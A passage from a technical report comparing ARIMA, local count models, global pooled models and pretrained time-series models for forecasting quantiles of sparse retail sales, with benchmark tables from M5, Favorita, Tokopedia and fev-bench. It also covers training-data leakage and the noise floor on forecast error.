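| DeepAR, Student-t | 0.766 | 0.821 | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.440 |

DeepAR's default output was a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but has fatter tails. With this default, DeepAR was far behind every other model. Changing only this setting to the negative binomial cut the average loss by 21% and the loss at the 0.995 quantile by three quarters, and brought DeepAR to within 3% of the winner. A symmetric distribution on small counts does more harm here than in the ARIMA example, probably because the fat tails push the top quantiles much too high.

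The Level Set Forecaster, applied to the winning entry of the Accuracy track, would have placed among the top five at this level. It does worse mainly at the highest quantiles, where the burstiness of a product's own sales matters most. At the 0.995 quantile, its loss is 57% above the winner's.

The second-, third- and fifth-placed entries did worse than a forecast of zero at three low quantile levels. On this scale, a forecast of zero scores 0.010 at the 0.005 level, 0.050 at 0.025 and 0.330 at 0.165. Replacing the runner-up's forecasts at those levels with zeros would have improved its average score from 0.357 to 0.349.

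### A comparison of local and global models

The M5 results do not show how much of the gain came from pooling, because the global entries also used more inputs and were tuned more than the local benchmarks. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues set up a more even test in January 2026, with 42,174 series from five datasets.

| Dataset | Series | Length | Horizon | Average ADI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5, Walmart products | 30,490 | 1,941 days | 28 days | 6.2 |
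| UCI, an online store | 1,191 | 76 days | 14 days | 10.1 |
| Auto, vehicle sales | 3,000 | 18 months | 6 months | 1.3 |
| Carparts | 2,493 | 45 months | 6 months | 5.6 |
| RAF, aircraft parts | 5,000 | 72 months | 12 months | 9.8 |

The study tested six neural networks and a version of LightGBM that outputs distribution parameters, each with three distributions: the negative binomial, the Tweedie and a hurdle-shifted negative binomial, which gives zero its own probability. It trained every combination ten times from different random starting points. Most studies train each model only once, so their rankings can depend on a lucky or unlucky start.

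The heavier models did not justify their computing time. Autoformer, a large transformer, was the slowest of all, and LightGBM took long to train because its tuning covered 100 combinations of settings. Both also gave noticeably different scores from run to run, and LightGBM with the Tweedie output failed numerically on M5. The researchers dropped both models at that stage and compared the rest with TiDE by the average difference over five scaled quantile losses and one squared-error score. The table shows the results with the Tweedie output, where a positive number means worse than TiDE.

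| Network | M5 | UCI | Auto | Carparts | RAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feed-forward network | 0.03 | 0.59 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| DLinear (two linear layers) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DeepAR | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| PatchTST (transformer) | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

With the negative binomial output, every network was within 0.02 of TiDE on M5's 30,490 long series. The choice of architecture mattered much more on the online store's 76 days of data, where TiDE was clearly ahead.

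The choice of distribution made little difference up to the 0.95 quantile but mattered at 0.99, where switching TiDE from the negative binomial to the Tweedie lowered its scaled loss by 0.13 on M5, 0.97 on the online store and 0.23 or 0.24 on the other three datasets. On vehicle sales, the hurdle-shifted version lowered the loss by a further 0.32.

For the local side, Damato, Rubattu and colleagues used empirical quantiles and four models with moving parameters. GAS-NB is a negative binomial whose mean has a level and a seasonal part, both of which move in whatever direction would have made the latest sales more probable. These are the scaled losses on M5:

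| Local method | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical quantiles | 1.84 | 1.71 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| iETS | 1.74 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| GAS-NB | 1.76 | 1.52 | 1.43 | 1.48 | 2.24 |
| TweedieGP | 1.75 | 1.44 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Markov Walk (normal errors) | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.77 | 3.00 |

The Markov Walk, the closest relative of ARIMA in the table, scored poorly partly because of its normal errors. Its mean forecasts on M5 were also worse than a plain average of past sales, with a squared-error score of 1.14 against 0.98 for empirical quantiles.

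TiDE beat all five local methods on M5 at every quantile and on squared error. Neither TiDE nor the local models used prices, weekdays or holidays, so the advantage came from pooling alone. The pooled networks also beat the local methods at every quantile on the car parts data, which has fewer than 2,500 series, each with under four years of monthly data, so the benefit does not require a retailer of Walmart's size. TiDE trained and forecast about ten times as fast as TweedieGP, the best local model.

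The aircraft parts were the main exception. They sell in about one month out of ten, sometimes in large amounts, and empirical quantiles beat the networks on them by squared error and at the 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles. On the online store data, the local methods performed almost identically, with scaled losses of about 3.1 at the median for all except the Markov Walk. A loss three times as high as on past data means that sales had changed in a way that could not be predicted from 76 days of history.

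### Sparser series from an online shop

M5 is fairly dense compared with online retail data. Long and colleagues used two years of daily sales for 246,361 products in one department of the online platform Tokopedia. For products classed as intermittent, 96% of the daily figures are zeros. Long and colleagues wanted a system robust and fast enough to run in production.

Their main proposal is to forecast at a higher level and divide the result. Tokopedia groups near-identical products into catalogues, so that all versions of one phone model form one catalogue. A global model forecasts each catalogue's mean sales, and the products then receive their historical shares. If a catalogue should sell five units tomorrow and the green version has had 12% of its sales, the green version's forecast is 0.6. The method then turns this mean into a distribution with the variance of the product's past sales:

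$$\hat p = \frac{\text{forecast mean}}{\text{past variance}}, \qquad \hat r = \text{forecast mean}\cdot\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

With a past variance of 1.2, $\hat p$ is 0.5 and $\hat r$ is 0.6. The 0.9 quantile is two units.

They compared this with local baselines, DeepAR and "direct" LightGBM models. They trained the direct models with the pinball loss on individual product series, pooled within each demand class, using a separate model for each quantile and each day ahead. The test covered 17,926 products and only two quantiles, 0.1 and 0.9. The table shows the average scaled pinball loss, with all products weighted equally. The classes refer to the catalogue each product belongs to.

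| Method | Smooth | Erratic | Lumpy | Intermittent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.360 | 0.442 | 0.528 | 0.604 |
| Average of past sales, normal errors | 0.357 | 0.431 | 0.490 | 0.515 |
| Empirical quantiles | 0.229 | 0.238 | 0.219 | 0.180 |
| DeepAR | 0.195 | 0.345 | 0.267 | 0.172 |
| Direct LightGBM | 0.196 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.174 |
| Top-down linear regression | 0.214 | 0.225 | 0.212 | 0.174 |
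| Top-down LightGBM (Tweedie loss) | 0.215 | 0.227 | 0.215 | 0.180 |

ARIMA did worse than even the plain average in all four classes, and its loss on intermittent products was more than three times that of empirical quantiles. The plain average and the empirical quantiles are both static, so the large gap between them comes from assuming a normal distribution.

For a product that sells one unit on one day in 24, a normal distribution with the right mean and variance has a 0.1 quantile of −0.21 and a 0.9 quantile of 0.30. Its total loss at these two levels is 93% higher than the loss from forecasting zero at both, and more than half of the excess comes from the negative quantile. Occasional large orders would widen the normal distribution and increase the gap. ARIMA would do better than this table suggests if the retailer set negative quantiles to zero, but it would still lose.

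The advantage of pooling shrinks as the products get sparser. Direct LightGBM's loss was lower than that of empirical quantiles by 14% on smooth products, 13% on erratic ones, 7% on lumpy ones and 3% on intermittent ones. DeepAR was less consistent, with the lowest loss in two classes but a loss 45% and 22% higher than that of empirical quantiles in the other two.

Training the direct models for 7% of the department's products took 295 hours on a machine with 16 virtual processors. The top-down linear regression took 15 minutes in all, matched the direct models on intermittent products and was 4% to 9% worse on the others. Long and colleagues concluded that the direct models' gains did not justify the computing time, and focused on the top-down method in the version they published in 2025.

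The negative binomial forecast's weakness is that its variance is estimated from past sales and stays fixed while the mean changes, as ARIMA's error variance does. The fixed variance did little harm on the online data, where the negative binomial beat the Poisson in most comparisons. On M5, the negative binomial did worse than the Poisson at product-store level. Long and colleagues suspect that the variance over five years no longer described current sales, and they advise estimating it from recent data only.

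### Boosted trees in the M5 and in 2026

Boosted trees won the M5 Uncertainty track but finished near the bottom of the January 2026 comparison, which used some of the same Walmart series. Aggregation level explains part of the contradiction. The 2026 comparison used only product-store series, which carried one twelfth of the M5 score, and the trees' lead at that level was modest. An almost unmodified DeepAR came within 3% of the winner there. The M5 winners found that neural networks matched LightGBM on the three product levels and fell behind only on the totals. The best entry at product-store level was de Rezende and colleagues' smoothing model.

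That explains a tie between trees and networks, but in 2026 the trees lost outright. The most likely reason is their inputs. In the M5, competitors gave LightGBM carefully chosen averages, ratios and calendar variables. In 2026 it received only the sales of each of the last 112 days, an identifier for the series and the time index. Each split in a tree tests one input. To detect that a slow seller's average has doubled, a tree would need to split on dozens of separate days, most of them zeros, whereas it would need only one split on a four-week average. The layers of TiDE and DLinear compute weighted averages themselves. In Long and colleagues' study, which also used only past sales, linear regression did as well as LightGBM. They found this somewhat surprising, but it fits the same explanation.

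The networks also had each series scaled to a common size, which the boosting software did not allow. Dividing each product's sales by its own average changes what a tree can learn, and the M5 winners used at least one input of that sort. Januschowski and colleagues count insensitivity to scale among the strengths of trees, but they mean insensitivity to multiplying one input by the same constant in every row.

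The form of the model matters too. The M5 winners fitted each quantile directly, while Damato, Rubattu and colleagues had LightGBM output the parameters of a distribution. They cite Long and colleagues as further evidence that boosted trees do poorly at probabilistic forecasts, which is only partly right. The direct quantile models in that study had the lowest loss in two classes and came within about 1% of the lowest in the other two. Long and colleagues objected to the computation these models required.

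Tuning is a weaker explanation, at least for single products. The 2026 trees had 100 rounds of random search on one validation window, while the M5 winners needed ten or fewer at these levels, though they validated over several years. Januschowski and colleagues attribute the trees' success to robust software with good default settings, and point to an entry that came 59th in the Accuracy track with hardly any feature engineering. None of the top teams reported changing the algorithm's code, so they could spend their time on inputs, validation and blending. A retailer with good data and an analyst who knows the business can do the same, but one that wants to feed in raw sales and do little else is probably better off with TiDE.

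### When pooling pays

Long and colleagues' results for Corporación Favorita depend heavily on the level of aggregation. The best pooled model, a linear regression, had a loss 8% lower than empirical quantiles on the 172,906 product-store series and 34% lower on the 3,998 series of products summed over all stores. Several of the LightGBM versions were slightly worse than empirical quantiles on the product-store series.

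Pooling also has diminishing returns. Long and colleagues fitted the same regression to random subsets of the series and measured its error on all series. For Favorita, the error stopped falling at around 5,000 series in the smooth and erratic classes and around 10,000 in the others. For Tokopedia's lumpy products, it stopped falling at around 20,000, and for its intermittent products, the regression did not beat the plain average at any sample size. A larger model could use more data than a regression on 100 past days, but a chain with a few thousand products should get most of the benefit of simple pooling.

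Price data are often cited as a reason to pool series, but these studies offer little evidence for it. The M5 winners, de Rezende and colleagues, Long and colleagues, and the 2026 comparison all left prices out. Nasios and Vogklis used them, but their entry differed from the others in so many other ways that the contribution of prices can't be isolated. Walmart's prices are steady, so M5 is a poor dataset for measuring the effect of prices. A global model that includes planned prices could gain far more at a chain that runs many promotions, because ARIMA fitted to past sales cannot account for upcoming promotions.

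Computing time grows with the number of products. Lokad, the software company whose team came sixth, reports that the winners needed "a couple hours" for one M5 forecast on a workstation. It guesses that Walmart manages over 100 million combinations of product and store, which would take tens of thousands of hours for every forecast. Lokad sells a competing approach, so it has reason to stress computing time, but its customers typically allow about two hours a day for refreshing forecasts and cannot use a slower method. Top-down regression, TiDE and empirical quantiles would be the candidates for retailers with that limit.

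Nasios and Vogklis report that, on one validation period, a mixture of ARIMA and exponential smoothing had lower errors than their pooled blend of boosted trees and neural networks on all three product levels. The mixture's overall score was very poor, however, because it forecast the totals so badly.

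## Pretrained forecasting models on retail data

The global models in the previous section learn from the retailer's own products. A pretrained forecasting model also learns from many series together, but its developers train it once, on data from many fields, and then publish it. A retailer passes a product's past sales to the model and gets back quantiles for the coming days, without fitting any parameters. Forecasters call this zero-shot forecasting.

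### From past sales to quantiles

Google Research released one of the newest of these models, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. It has about 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points, including Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and synthetic series. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes how it works.

The model first puts every series on a common scale, usually by subtracting the series' mean and dividing by its standard deviation. TimesFM-3 uses an iterative version of this. The hobby article that sold 0, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.66, so a day without sales becomes −0.60 and a day with two sales becomes 2.41.

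It then cuts the scaled series into patches of 32 days and converts each patch into a token, a list of 1,280 numbers. A full M5 history of 1,941 days makes 61 patches. Twenty transformer layers process the tokens much as a language model processes pieces of words, with each patch using information from the patches before it.

The last layer produces nine quantiles for each future day, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. One pass covers the whole forecast period, in blocks of 64 days. Reversing the scaling converts the quantiles into units. For example, if the scaled 0.9 quantile for the hobby article is 0.9, the forecast is 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.4, or about 1.0 unit.

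Amazon's original Chronos model produced quantiles by drawing sample paths one step at a time, as DeepAR does. Its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, output quantiles for all the forecast days at once, and their developers trained them with the pinball loss, according to *Chronos-2* (2026). Chronos-2 also accepts prices and promotions as extra rows next to the sales row. Their future values are filled in where the retailer knows them, while future sales are left blank.

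### What this means for series of zeros

None of these steps is specific to counts, so the quantiles can be fractions. They can also be out of order. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated slow-selling products and found that a lower TimesFM-3 quantile exceeded a higher one in 32% to 46% of the forecast steps. Sorting the nine quantiles corrects the order.

Patches hold little information about very slow sellers. If a product sells on one day in 50, about 52% of its 32-day patches contain no sale at all, and the network receives the same input for each of those.

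The range of the quantiles is a bigger limitation for a store. The hobby article sells on three days in ten, so seven of its nine deciles should be zero. For a product that sells on fewer than one day in ten, all nine should be zero. TimesFM-3 does not output the 0.952 quantile that the store in the newsvendor example needed, or the 0.975 and 0.995 quantiles used in the M5. Timestral, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, returns 21 quantiles, and models that draw samples can in principle supply any quantile.

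Many pretrained models also report the median as their point forecast. *When, Not How Much* notes that this forecast is zero whether a day has a 1% or a 49% chance of a sale. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, ran an earlier version of TimesFM on M5 and found that its median forecasts fell well below the actual totals, so they used its mean output instead.

### Daily sales of one product in one store

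The best source for a comparison with ARIMA is *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, 20 of them on retail data. Its score is the doubled pinball loss at the nine deciles, divided by the seasonal naive forecast's past error, with every series counting equally. *Baguan-TS* (2026), a paper on another pretrained model, lists the benchmark's official scores for each task. The M5 task uses all 30,490 product-store series and one 28-day test period. The table also gives the loss per unit sold, which gives more weight to fast sellers. None of these methods used prices or events.

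| Method | Scaled loss | Loss per unit sold |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 1.255 | 0.859 |
| ETS | 0.853 | 0.616 |
| ARIMA | 0.852 | 0.612 |
| Sundial | 0.852 | 0.637 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.729 | 0.562 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.719 | 0.551 |
| TiRex | 0.714 | 0.552 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.710 | 0.551 |
| Toto-1.0 | 0.708 | 0.550 |

Five of the six pretrained models have a scaled loss 14% to 17% below ARIMA's, and they are within about 3% of each other. Their loss per unit sold is 8% to 10% below ARIMA's. The sixth model, Sundial, ties with ARIMA on scaled loss and does worse on loss per unit sold.

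The five models achieved this solid lead over ARIMA without any fitting. They are also fast. At the benchmark's median speeds, TiRex would forecast all the M5 product-store series in about a minute on one graphics processor, while ARIMA would take about 1.7 hours on a 16-core machine. These figures are rough because speed depends on the length of the series.

### How much of the lead comes from the normal distribution

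ARIMA's normal errors fit these series badly, so any method with a better-shaped distribution should beat it on them. In the running example, the true distribution is negative binomial with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2.25. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance has an average loss over the nine deciles 12% higher than the true distribution's, or 8% higher if the forecaster sets negative quantiles to zero. The gap is larger for slower sellers.

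Local count models beat ARIMA by similar margins without pretraining. In the comparison by Damato, Rubattu and colleagues, TweedieGP's loss on M5 was 13% to 24% lower than that of the Markov Walk, a model related to ARIMA, at quantiles from the median to 0.9. The parallel is rough because the two studies used different scales and different versions of ARIMA. The statistical methods in fev-bench are ARIMA, ETS, the Theta method, an ensemble and three naive forecasts. None is designed for counts, and the benchmark omits empirical quantiles, so it cannot show whether a pretrained model beats the simple methods that already beat ARIMA on sparse series.

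Ebrahim and colleagues ran that test on simulated data. Their slow-selling product sells on 30% of days, and the size of each sale is one plus a Poisson number with a mean of 4. They generated 200 series at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 periods, and forecast 12 periods ahead. The table gives the range of the scaled pinball loss over the four lengths.

| Method | Scaled pinball loss |
|---|---|
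| ARIMA | 0.341–0.380 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.294–0.328 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.290–0.323 |
| TiRex | 0.289–0.324 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.288–0.325 |
| iETS | 0.283–0.306 |
| Empirical deciles of the series | 0.282–0.314 |

TimesFM-3's loss was about 15% lower than that of the classical methods, close to the lead pretrained models have on M5. Empirical deciles, which need one line of code, did slightly better than TimesFM-3 at every length. Ebrahim and colleagues conclude that on such series the model's forecasts are much like the distribution of the product's past sales.

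The simulated days are independent and the sales rate never changes, which is the best case for forecasting from raw sales history. The sales rates of real products change over time. On M5, smoothing models with a moving mean did better than empirical quantiles in the middle of the distribution, and a pretrained model that follows recent sales could have the same advantage. None of these studies scored pretrained models on M5 against both empirical quantiles and count models, so the size of any such advantage is unknown.

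Some evaluations use a weaker baseline than ARIMA. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) gives TimesFM-3's errors on short-horizon tasks as 0.51 to 0.70 times those of the seasonal naive forecast. On daily M5 sales, ARIMA's loss is 0.68 times the seasonal naive's, so a model with a ratio in that range may do no better than ARIMA.

### Totals, weekly sales and promotions

The benchmark's other retail tasks are mostly less sparse. The next table shows how much lower the losses of two pretrained models were than ARIMA's on each task. TiRex uses only past sales, while Baguan-TS also uses any future information in the dataset, such as prices, promotions and holidays. The losses in different rows are on different scales.

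| Data | One series for each | ARIMA's loss | TiRex | Baguan-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5, daily | Product and store | 0.852 | −16% | −15% |
| M5, weekly | Product and store | 0.937 | −4% | −4% |
| M5, monthly | Product and store | 1.046 | −7% | −4% |
| Rohlik, daily | Product and warehouse | 1.276 | −10% | −32% |
| Rohlik, weekly | Product and warehouse | 1.803 | −21% | −34% |
| Favorita, daily | Product family and store | 1.222 | −21% | −21% |
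| Favorita, weekly | Product family and store | 2.297 | −11% | −13% |
| Favorita, monthly | Product family and store | 2.038 | −9% | −3% |
| Rossmann, daily | Store | 0.562 | −4% | −52% |
| Rossmann, weekly | Store | 0.521 | −8% | −47% |
| Walmart, weekly | Department and store | 1.021 | −31% | −25% |

Rohlik is an online grocer and Rossmann a chain of drugstores. The last row comes from an older Walmart competition.

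On M5, TiRex's lead drops from 16% to 4% when the same products' daily sales are summed by week. Weekly sums contain fewer zeros and are closer to normally distributed, which fits the view that much of the daily lead comes from capturing the shape of the sales distribution. Measured per unit sold, the lead falls less, from 10% to 6%.

The Rossmann data mark promotions, holidays and store closures, and access to these inputs matters more than the choice of model. Without them, no pretrained model beat ARIMA by more than 11% on the daily task. TabPFN-TS, which uses them, had a loss of 0.232, 59% below ARIMA's. A model given the closure dates can forecast zero sales for those days, while a model using only past sales may miss a closure. ARIMA's score is close to those of the models without these inputs, so it probably had none either. A retailer could add the same inputs to ARIMA as regression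 variables, but nobody has shown how much of the 59% gap would remain.

On M5, Baguan-TS did slightly worse than TiRex and Toto even though it used prices, events and SNAP days as inputs. Walmart's steady prices may be one reason these inputs didn't help. Baguan-TS also had an advantage over the one-pass models, because its forecasts blend two to nine configurations chosen on validation data.

Known future inputs improve forecasts on average across many fields. On the 42 fev-bench tasks that have inputs varying over time, they reduced Chronos-2's loss by about 10% and TabPFN-TS's by about 13%. *$t_0$* (2026) reports a similar average gain for its own model over 30 tasks with known future inputs, but the inputs made forecasts worse on 11 of them, by 15% in one case. A retailer should therefore test whether the promotion calendar improves a model's forecasts for its own products.

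Iyer and Dabbeeru's study from October 2026 comes closest to the comparison a retailer would run. It covers M5, Favorita, six product categories from the Chicago chain Dominick's and a set of breakfast products, with TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Timestral among the methods. It does not include ARIMA, and it mostly measures squared error, so it provides little evidence about quantile forecasts. Iyer and Dabbeeru ran the pretrained models as published and tuned only their two main models, LightGBM and a neural network that carries each product's state forward under the price plan. They recommend averaging the forecasts from those two. In a result directly relevant to sparse series, no model forecast the chance of zero sales better than the product's own past share of days or weeks without sales, except on the breakfast data.

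### Test data seen in training

Most of the data in these tests are public, and M5 has been online since 2020, so a developer who collects a trillion data points may well have included it. Shchur and colleagues distinguish two kinds of overlap between training and test data. If the training data contain the test weeks, the score is inflated. If they contain only the earlier part of the series, the model has still trained on a series that is supposed to be new to it.

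Ebrahim and colleagues cite Meyer and colleagues (2025), who examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models and found that only about 6% had never been in any model's training data. An overlap of just 0.1% between training and evaluation data could change a model's percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

Shchur and colleagues ask developers to report overlaps between their models' training data and the benchmark's tasks. Of the 100 tasks, 28 overlap for Moirai-2.0, 10 for TimesFM-2.5, 8 for Toto, 1 for TiRex, and none for the two Chronos models. On the affected tasks, the benchmark replaces the model's score with that of Chronos-Bolt. Excluding Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks that overlap for any other model did not change the ranking.

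This depends on honest and complete reports, and the rule counts an overlap only if the developer trained on the data at the same frequency. A model trained on daily M5 sales would be treated as new to the weekly M5 task, even though the weekly figures are sums of the daily ones.

*Baguan-TS* reports scores for TimesFM-2.5 that look like a case of leakage. On three electricity tasks, the model has losses of 0.19, 0.14 and 0.16, while the next best models have 0.66, 0.42 and 0.51. Without leakage, a model rarely beats the next best by a factor of three. On the retail tasks in the table, its scores are at most about 5% better than those of the next best model that uses only past sales.

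Chronos-Bolt's result is the strongest evidence against leakage on M5. It beat ARIMA by 14% on the daily series, and Amazon reports no overlap between its training data and M5. However, Amazon's researchers also built the benchmark, and Shchur and Ansari worked on Chronos-2, which ranks first on it. Their reports of zero overlap should therefore be checked independently, though anyone can rerun the published code.

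Developers and evaluators have tried several ways round the problem:

- *GIFT-Eval* (2024), another large benchmark, comes with a separate training collection that does not overlap with its tests.
- The developers of $t_0$ excluded every fev-bench dataset from training.
- *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) trains a model on simulated series and keeps real data for testing.
- Ebrahim and colleagues tested on 101 macroeconomic series observed after the models' documented training data. TimesFM-3 was statistically level with the classical methods there.

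None of these gives a result for one product in one store without the risk that the model saw the test data in pretraining. Any retailer could get such a result by testing on its own recent, unpublished sales.

### Averages over mostly smooth series

Benchmark averages are weak evidence of how well pretrained models forecast slow sellers. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) argues that smooth, regular series dominate the public benchmarks for these models, and the counts in *When, Not How Much* support this. Only 24% of GIFT-Eval's forecast windows contain at least 40% zeros. In BOOM, a benchmark of data from computer systems, the share is 1.6%.

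TiRex's lead over ARIMA depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Its loss is about 27% lower than ARIMA's over all 100 fev-bench tasks, but only 16% lower on the daily M5 product-store series and 4% lower on the weekly ones. The overall figure slightly overstates the lead, because ARIMA ran out of time on four tasks and was given the seasonal naive's score on them. Shchur and colleagues address the criticism that the mix is lopsided by giving each field, or each data frequency, the same total weight, and the ranking hardly changes. This corrects for an excess of energy data but doesn't change the share of sparse series.

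*When, Not How Much* tested 12 pretrained models on sparse series by having them predict which of the next 64 days would have sales. A random ordering of the days scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On M5, a simple reference such as the product's past sales rate by weekday scored 0.043. The best pretrained model beat it by 0.013, and the median model was slightly worse. On Favorita's product-store series, the reference scored 0.103 and the best model beat it by 0.023.

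The models contain more information about sale days than appears in their forecasts. When the researchers froze the networks and trained a linear layer on top to predict whether a product would sell, the best result beat the reference by 0.033 on M5 and by 0.092 on Favorita. This requires training data and some engineering, which a pretrained model is supposed to avoid. Averaging the predicted quantiles requires neither, and for most models that report a median, the average ranked the days better than the median did.

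A retailer should also read the licence before trying one of these models. TimesFM-3's weights are free for non-commercial use only, so a shop cannot use them to plan its stock.

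## Why the gains over simple baselines are small

On daily sales of one product in one store, the best methods so far beat ARIMA by roughly 8% to 17%, depending on the score. The margins at this level were smaller in the M5 Accuracy track. Makridakis and colleagues compared the top 50 teams with the best benchmark, exponential smoothing. The teams' average error was 40% lower for total sales but only 3% lower on the three product levels. At product-store level, the benchmark's error was 0.915, compared with 0.917 for ARIMA fitted to the same series and 0.884 for the overall winner.

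Forecasters have offered several explanations for this, and some hold up better than others.

### Noise that no forecast can remove

Suppose a forecaster knows that a product's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of one unit. The forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is the median, which is also one unit. The product sells nothing on 36.8% of days, when the forecast is one unit too high, and this adds 0.368 to the average error. Because the forecast equals the mean, the days with two or more sales must add the same amount. The expected absolute error is therefore 0.74 units, or 74% of average sales, and no forecast can do better. For a Poisson product that sells an average of 100 units a day, the same calculation gives an error of 8%.

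*Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (Tichy, Babounikau et al., 2022) uses the Poisson distribution as an approximate floor for the variance of grocery sales. If many customers visit a store and each has a small chance of buying one unit, the number sold is very nearly Poisson. Some customers buy more than one, which raises the floor. At the British chain Sainsbury's, 87.5% of items are bought singly, 9.8% in pairs and 1.5% in threes. Multiplying each share by its purchase size and adding the results gives the ratio of variance to mean, which is about 1.16 if the remaining items sell in fours. Multiple purchases alone therefore explain little of the variance of 2.25 at a mean of 1 in this report's running example.

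To find the lowest achievable error on M5, Tichy and colleagues took the actual sales from 25 April to 22 May 2016 and worked out daily selling rates that could have produced them as Poisson draws. This hindsight forecast treats all variation beyond Poisson noise as predictable, so a real forecast is very unlikely to match it. Its absolute error was still 37% of sales in one food department, 50% in a household department and 77% in a hobby department whose products sell about one unit every three days. A competitor's published LightGBM model had errors of 57% in the food department and 66% in the household department. By this measure, noise made up at least 65% of the model's error on food and 75% on household goods.

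Forecasts still have some room for improvement. Tichy and colleagues rated forecasts on a scale where 100% is the Poisson ideal. On M5, LightGBM scored 66%, and the average of sales on the same weekday over the last four weeks scored 57%. The forecasts that Blue Yonder, the researchers' employer, sells to Sainsbury's scored 85%. That was an easier test, because those forecasts looked one day ahead and used prices, promotions and weather, while the M5 models looked up to 28 days ahead. Still, the result suggests that better information can bring a forecast closer to the Poisson ideal than better algorithms have so far on M5.

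Noise also makes real improvements look small in a score. If a forecast of the mean is off by $\delta$ standard deviations of the noise, its root mean squared error is

$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The exponential smoothing benchmark's error at product-store level was 3.5% higher than the winner's. If the winner's forecasts had been perfect, this would correspond to a $\delta$ of 0.27. For the running example, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the benchmark would then typically miss the true mean by 0.4 units on a product that sells one unit a day. So a method can be much better at estimating a product's sales rate and still gain only a few per cent in the score.

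### Whole-number quantiles

Sales quantiles are whole numbers, so two forecasters can disagree about a product's mean and still give the same quantile. The median of a Poisson distribution is zero for means up to 0.693, where the probability of no sales, $e^{-\mu}$, is at least one half. It is then one for means up to 1.678, where the probability of selling at most one unit, $e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)$, falls to one half. The 0.975 quantile is three units for every mean between 0.62 and 1.09.

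If the true mean is 1, any forecast mean between 0.75 and 1.35 raises the average pinball loss over the nine M5 levels by less than 1%. This alone may not be enough to explain why careful models gain so little, because the thresholds at which quantiles jump are in different places for different products, and a forecaster with 30,490 series will meet all of them. The table shows how much the nine-level loss rises for Poisson products when the forecast mean is 20% too high. The last column gives the increase for a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, where an error of $\delta$ standard deviations raises the loss by about $\delta^2/2$.

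| True mean | Whole-number quantiles | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 1.25 | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 1.5 | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Average | 2.0% | 2.3% |

At means of 0.5 and 0.75, the right and wrong forecasts have identical quantiles at all nine levels. At 1.25 and 1.5, the wrong forecast crosses several thresholds at once and is penalized more than it would be without rounding. The two columns have nearly the same average, so rounding to whole numbers hides differences on individual products but does not shrink the gains over a large assortment by much. The average is low because of noise and because the score only lightly penalizes a distribution of the wrong shape. For a Poisson product that sells one unit a day, a 20% error is only 0.2 standard deviations.

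### Estimation error

A model that describes sales correctly can still forecast worse than one that is wrong, because it has to estimate its parameters from noisy data. The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

$$\text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance of the estimate}$$

Bias is the average amount by which the method's estimate misses the true mean, and variance measures how much that estimate would change if the same product had a different random history. Flexible models usually have less bias and more variance.

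Suppose the product in the running example really sells more on Saturdays. With one year of data, the Saturday average comes from 52 days and has a variance of 2.25/52, or 0.043, while the average over all days has a variance of 0.006. The overall average is therefore the better forecast for Saturdays unless Saturday sales differ from it by more than about 19%, the square root of the difference between the two variances. With the full M5 history, the threshold drops to 8%.

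More history does not help a method that gives most of its weight to recent days. *When Does Pooling Pay?*, a 2025 paper on intermittent demand, proves that an average whose weights shrink by a factor $w$ per period has a variance of at least

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1-w}{1+w}$$

however long the series is. Exponential smoothing with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 has a $w$ of 0.9, so the floor is 5.3% of the variance of sales, as *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025) implies. For the running example, the smoothed mean typically misses by 0.34 units even if the true mean never changes. A plain average of the whole history would beat it as long as sales had moved by less than about a third. This fits the small benefit of following changes over time that the static baselines showed for slow sellers.

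The Accuracy-track benchmarks show estimation error at product-store level:

- A small neural network fitted to each series separately scored 0.943. A network of the same type fitted to a sample from all the series scored 0.920, although it also had two extra inputs describing how sparse each series was.
- Croston's method with smoothing parameters tuned for each series scored 0.928, against 0.926 with a fixed value of 0.1.
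- The average of the exponential smoothing and ARIMA forecasts scored 0.907, better than either alone, because averaging cancels some of their separate errors.
- The seasonal naive forecast scored 1.176, 33% above the winner. It estimates a day's sales from a single earlier day, and if sales were otherwise steady, this would double the squared error and raise its square root by 41%.

Pooling reduces variance, which is one reason global models do better than local ones here. Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, trained the same kind of LightGBM model on groups of different sizes and tested it on five successive four-week periods. The average error at product-store level fell slightly as the groups grew, from 0.844 with a separate model for each department in each store to 0.837 with one for each store and 0.833 with a single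 model for all the series.

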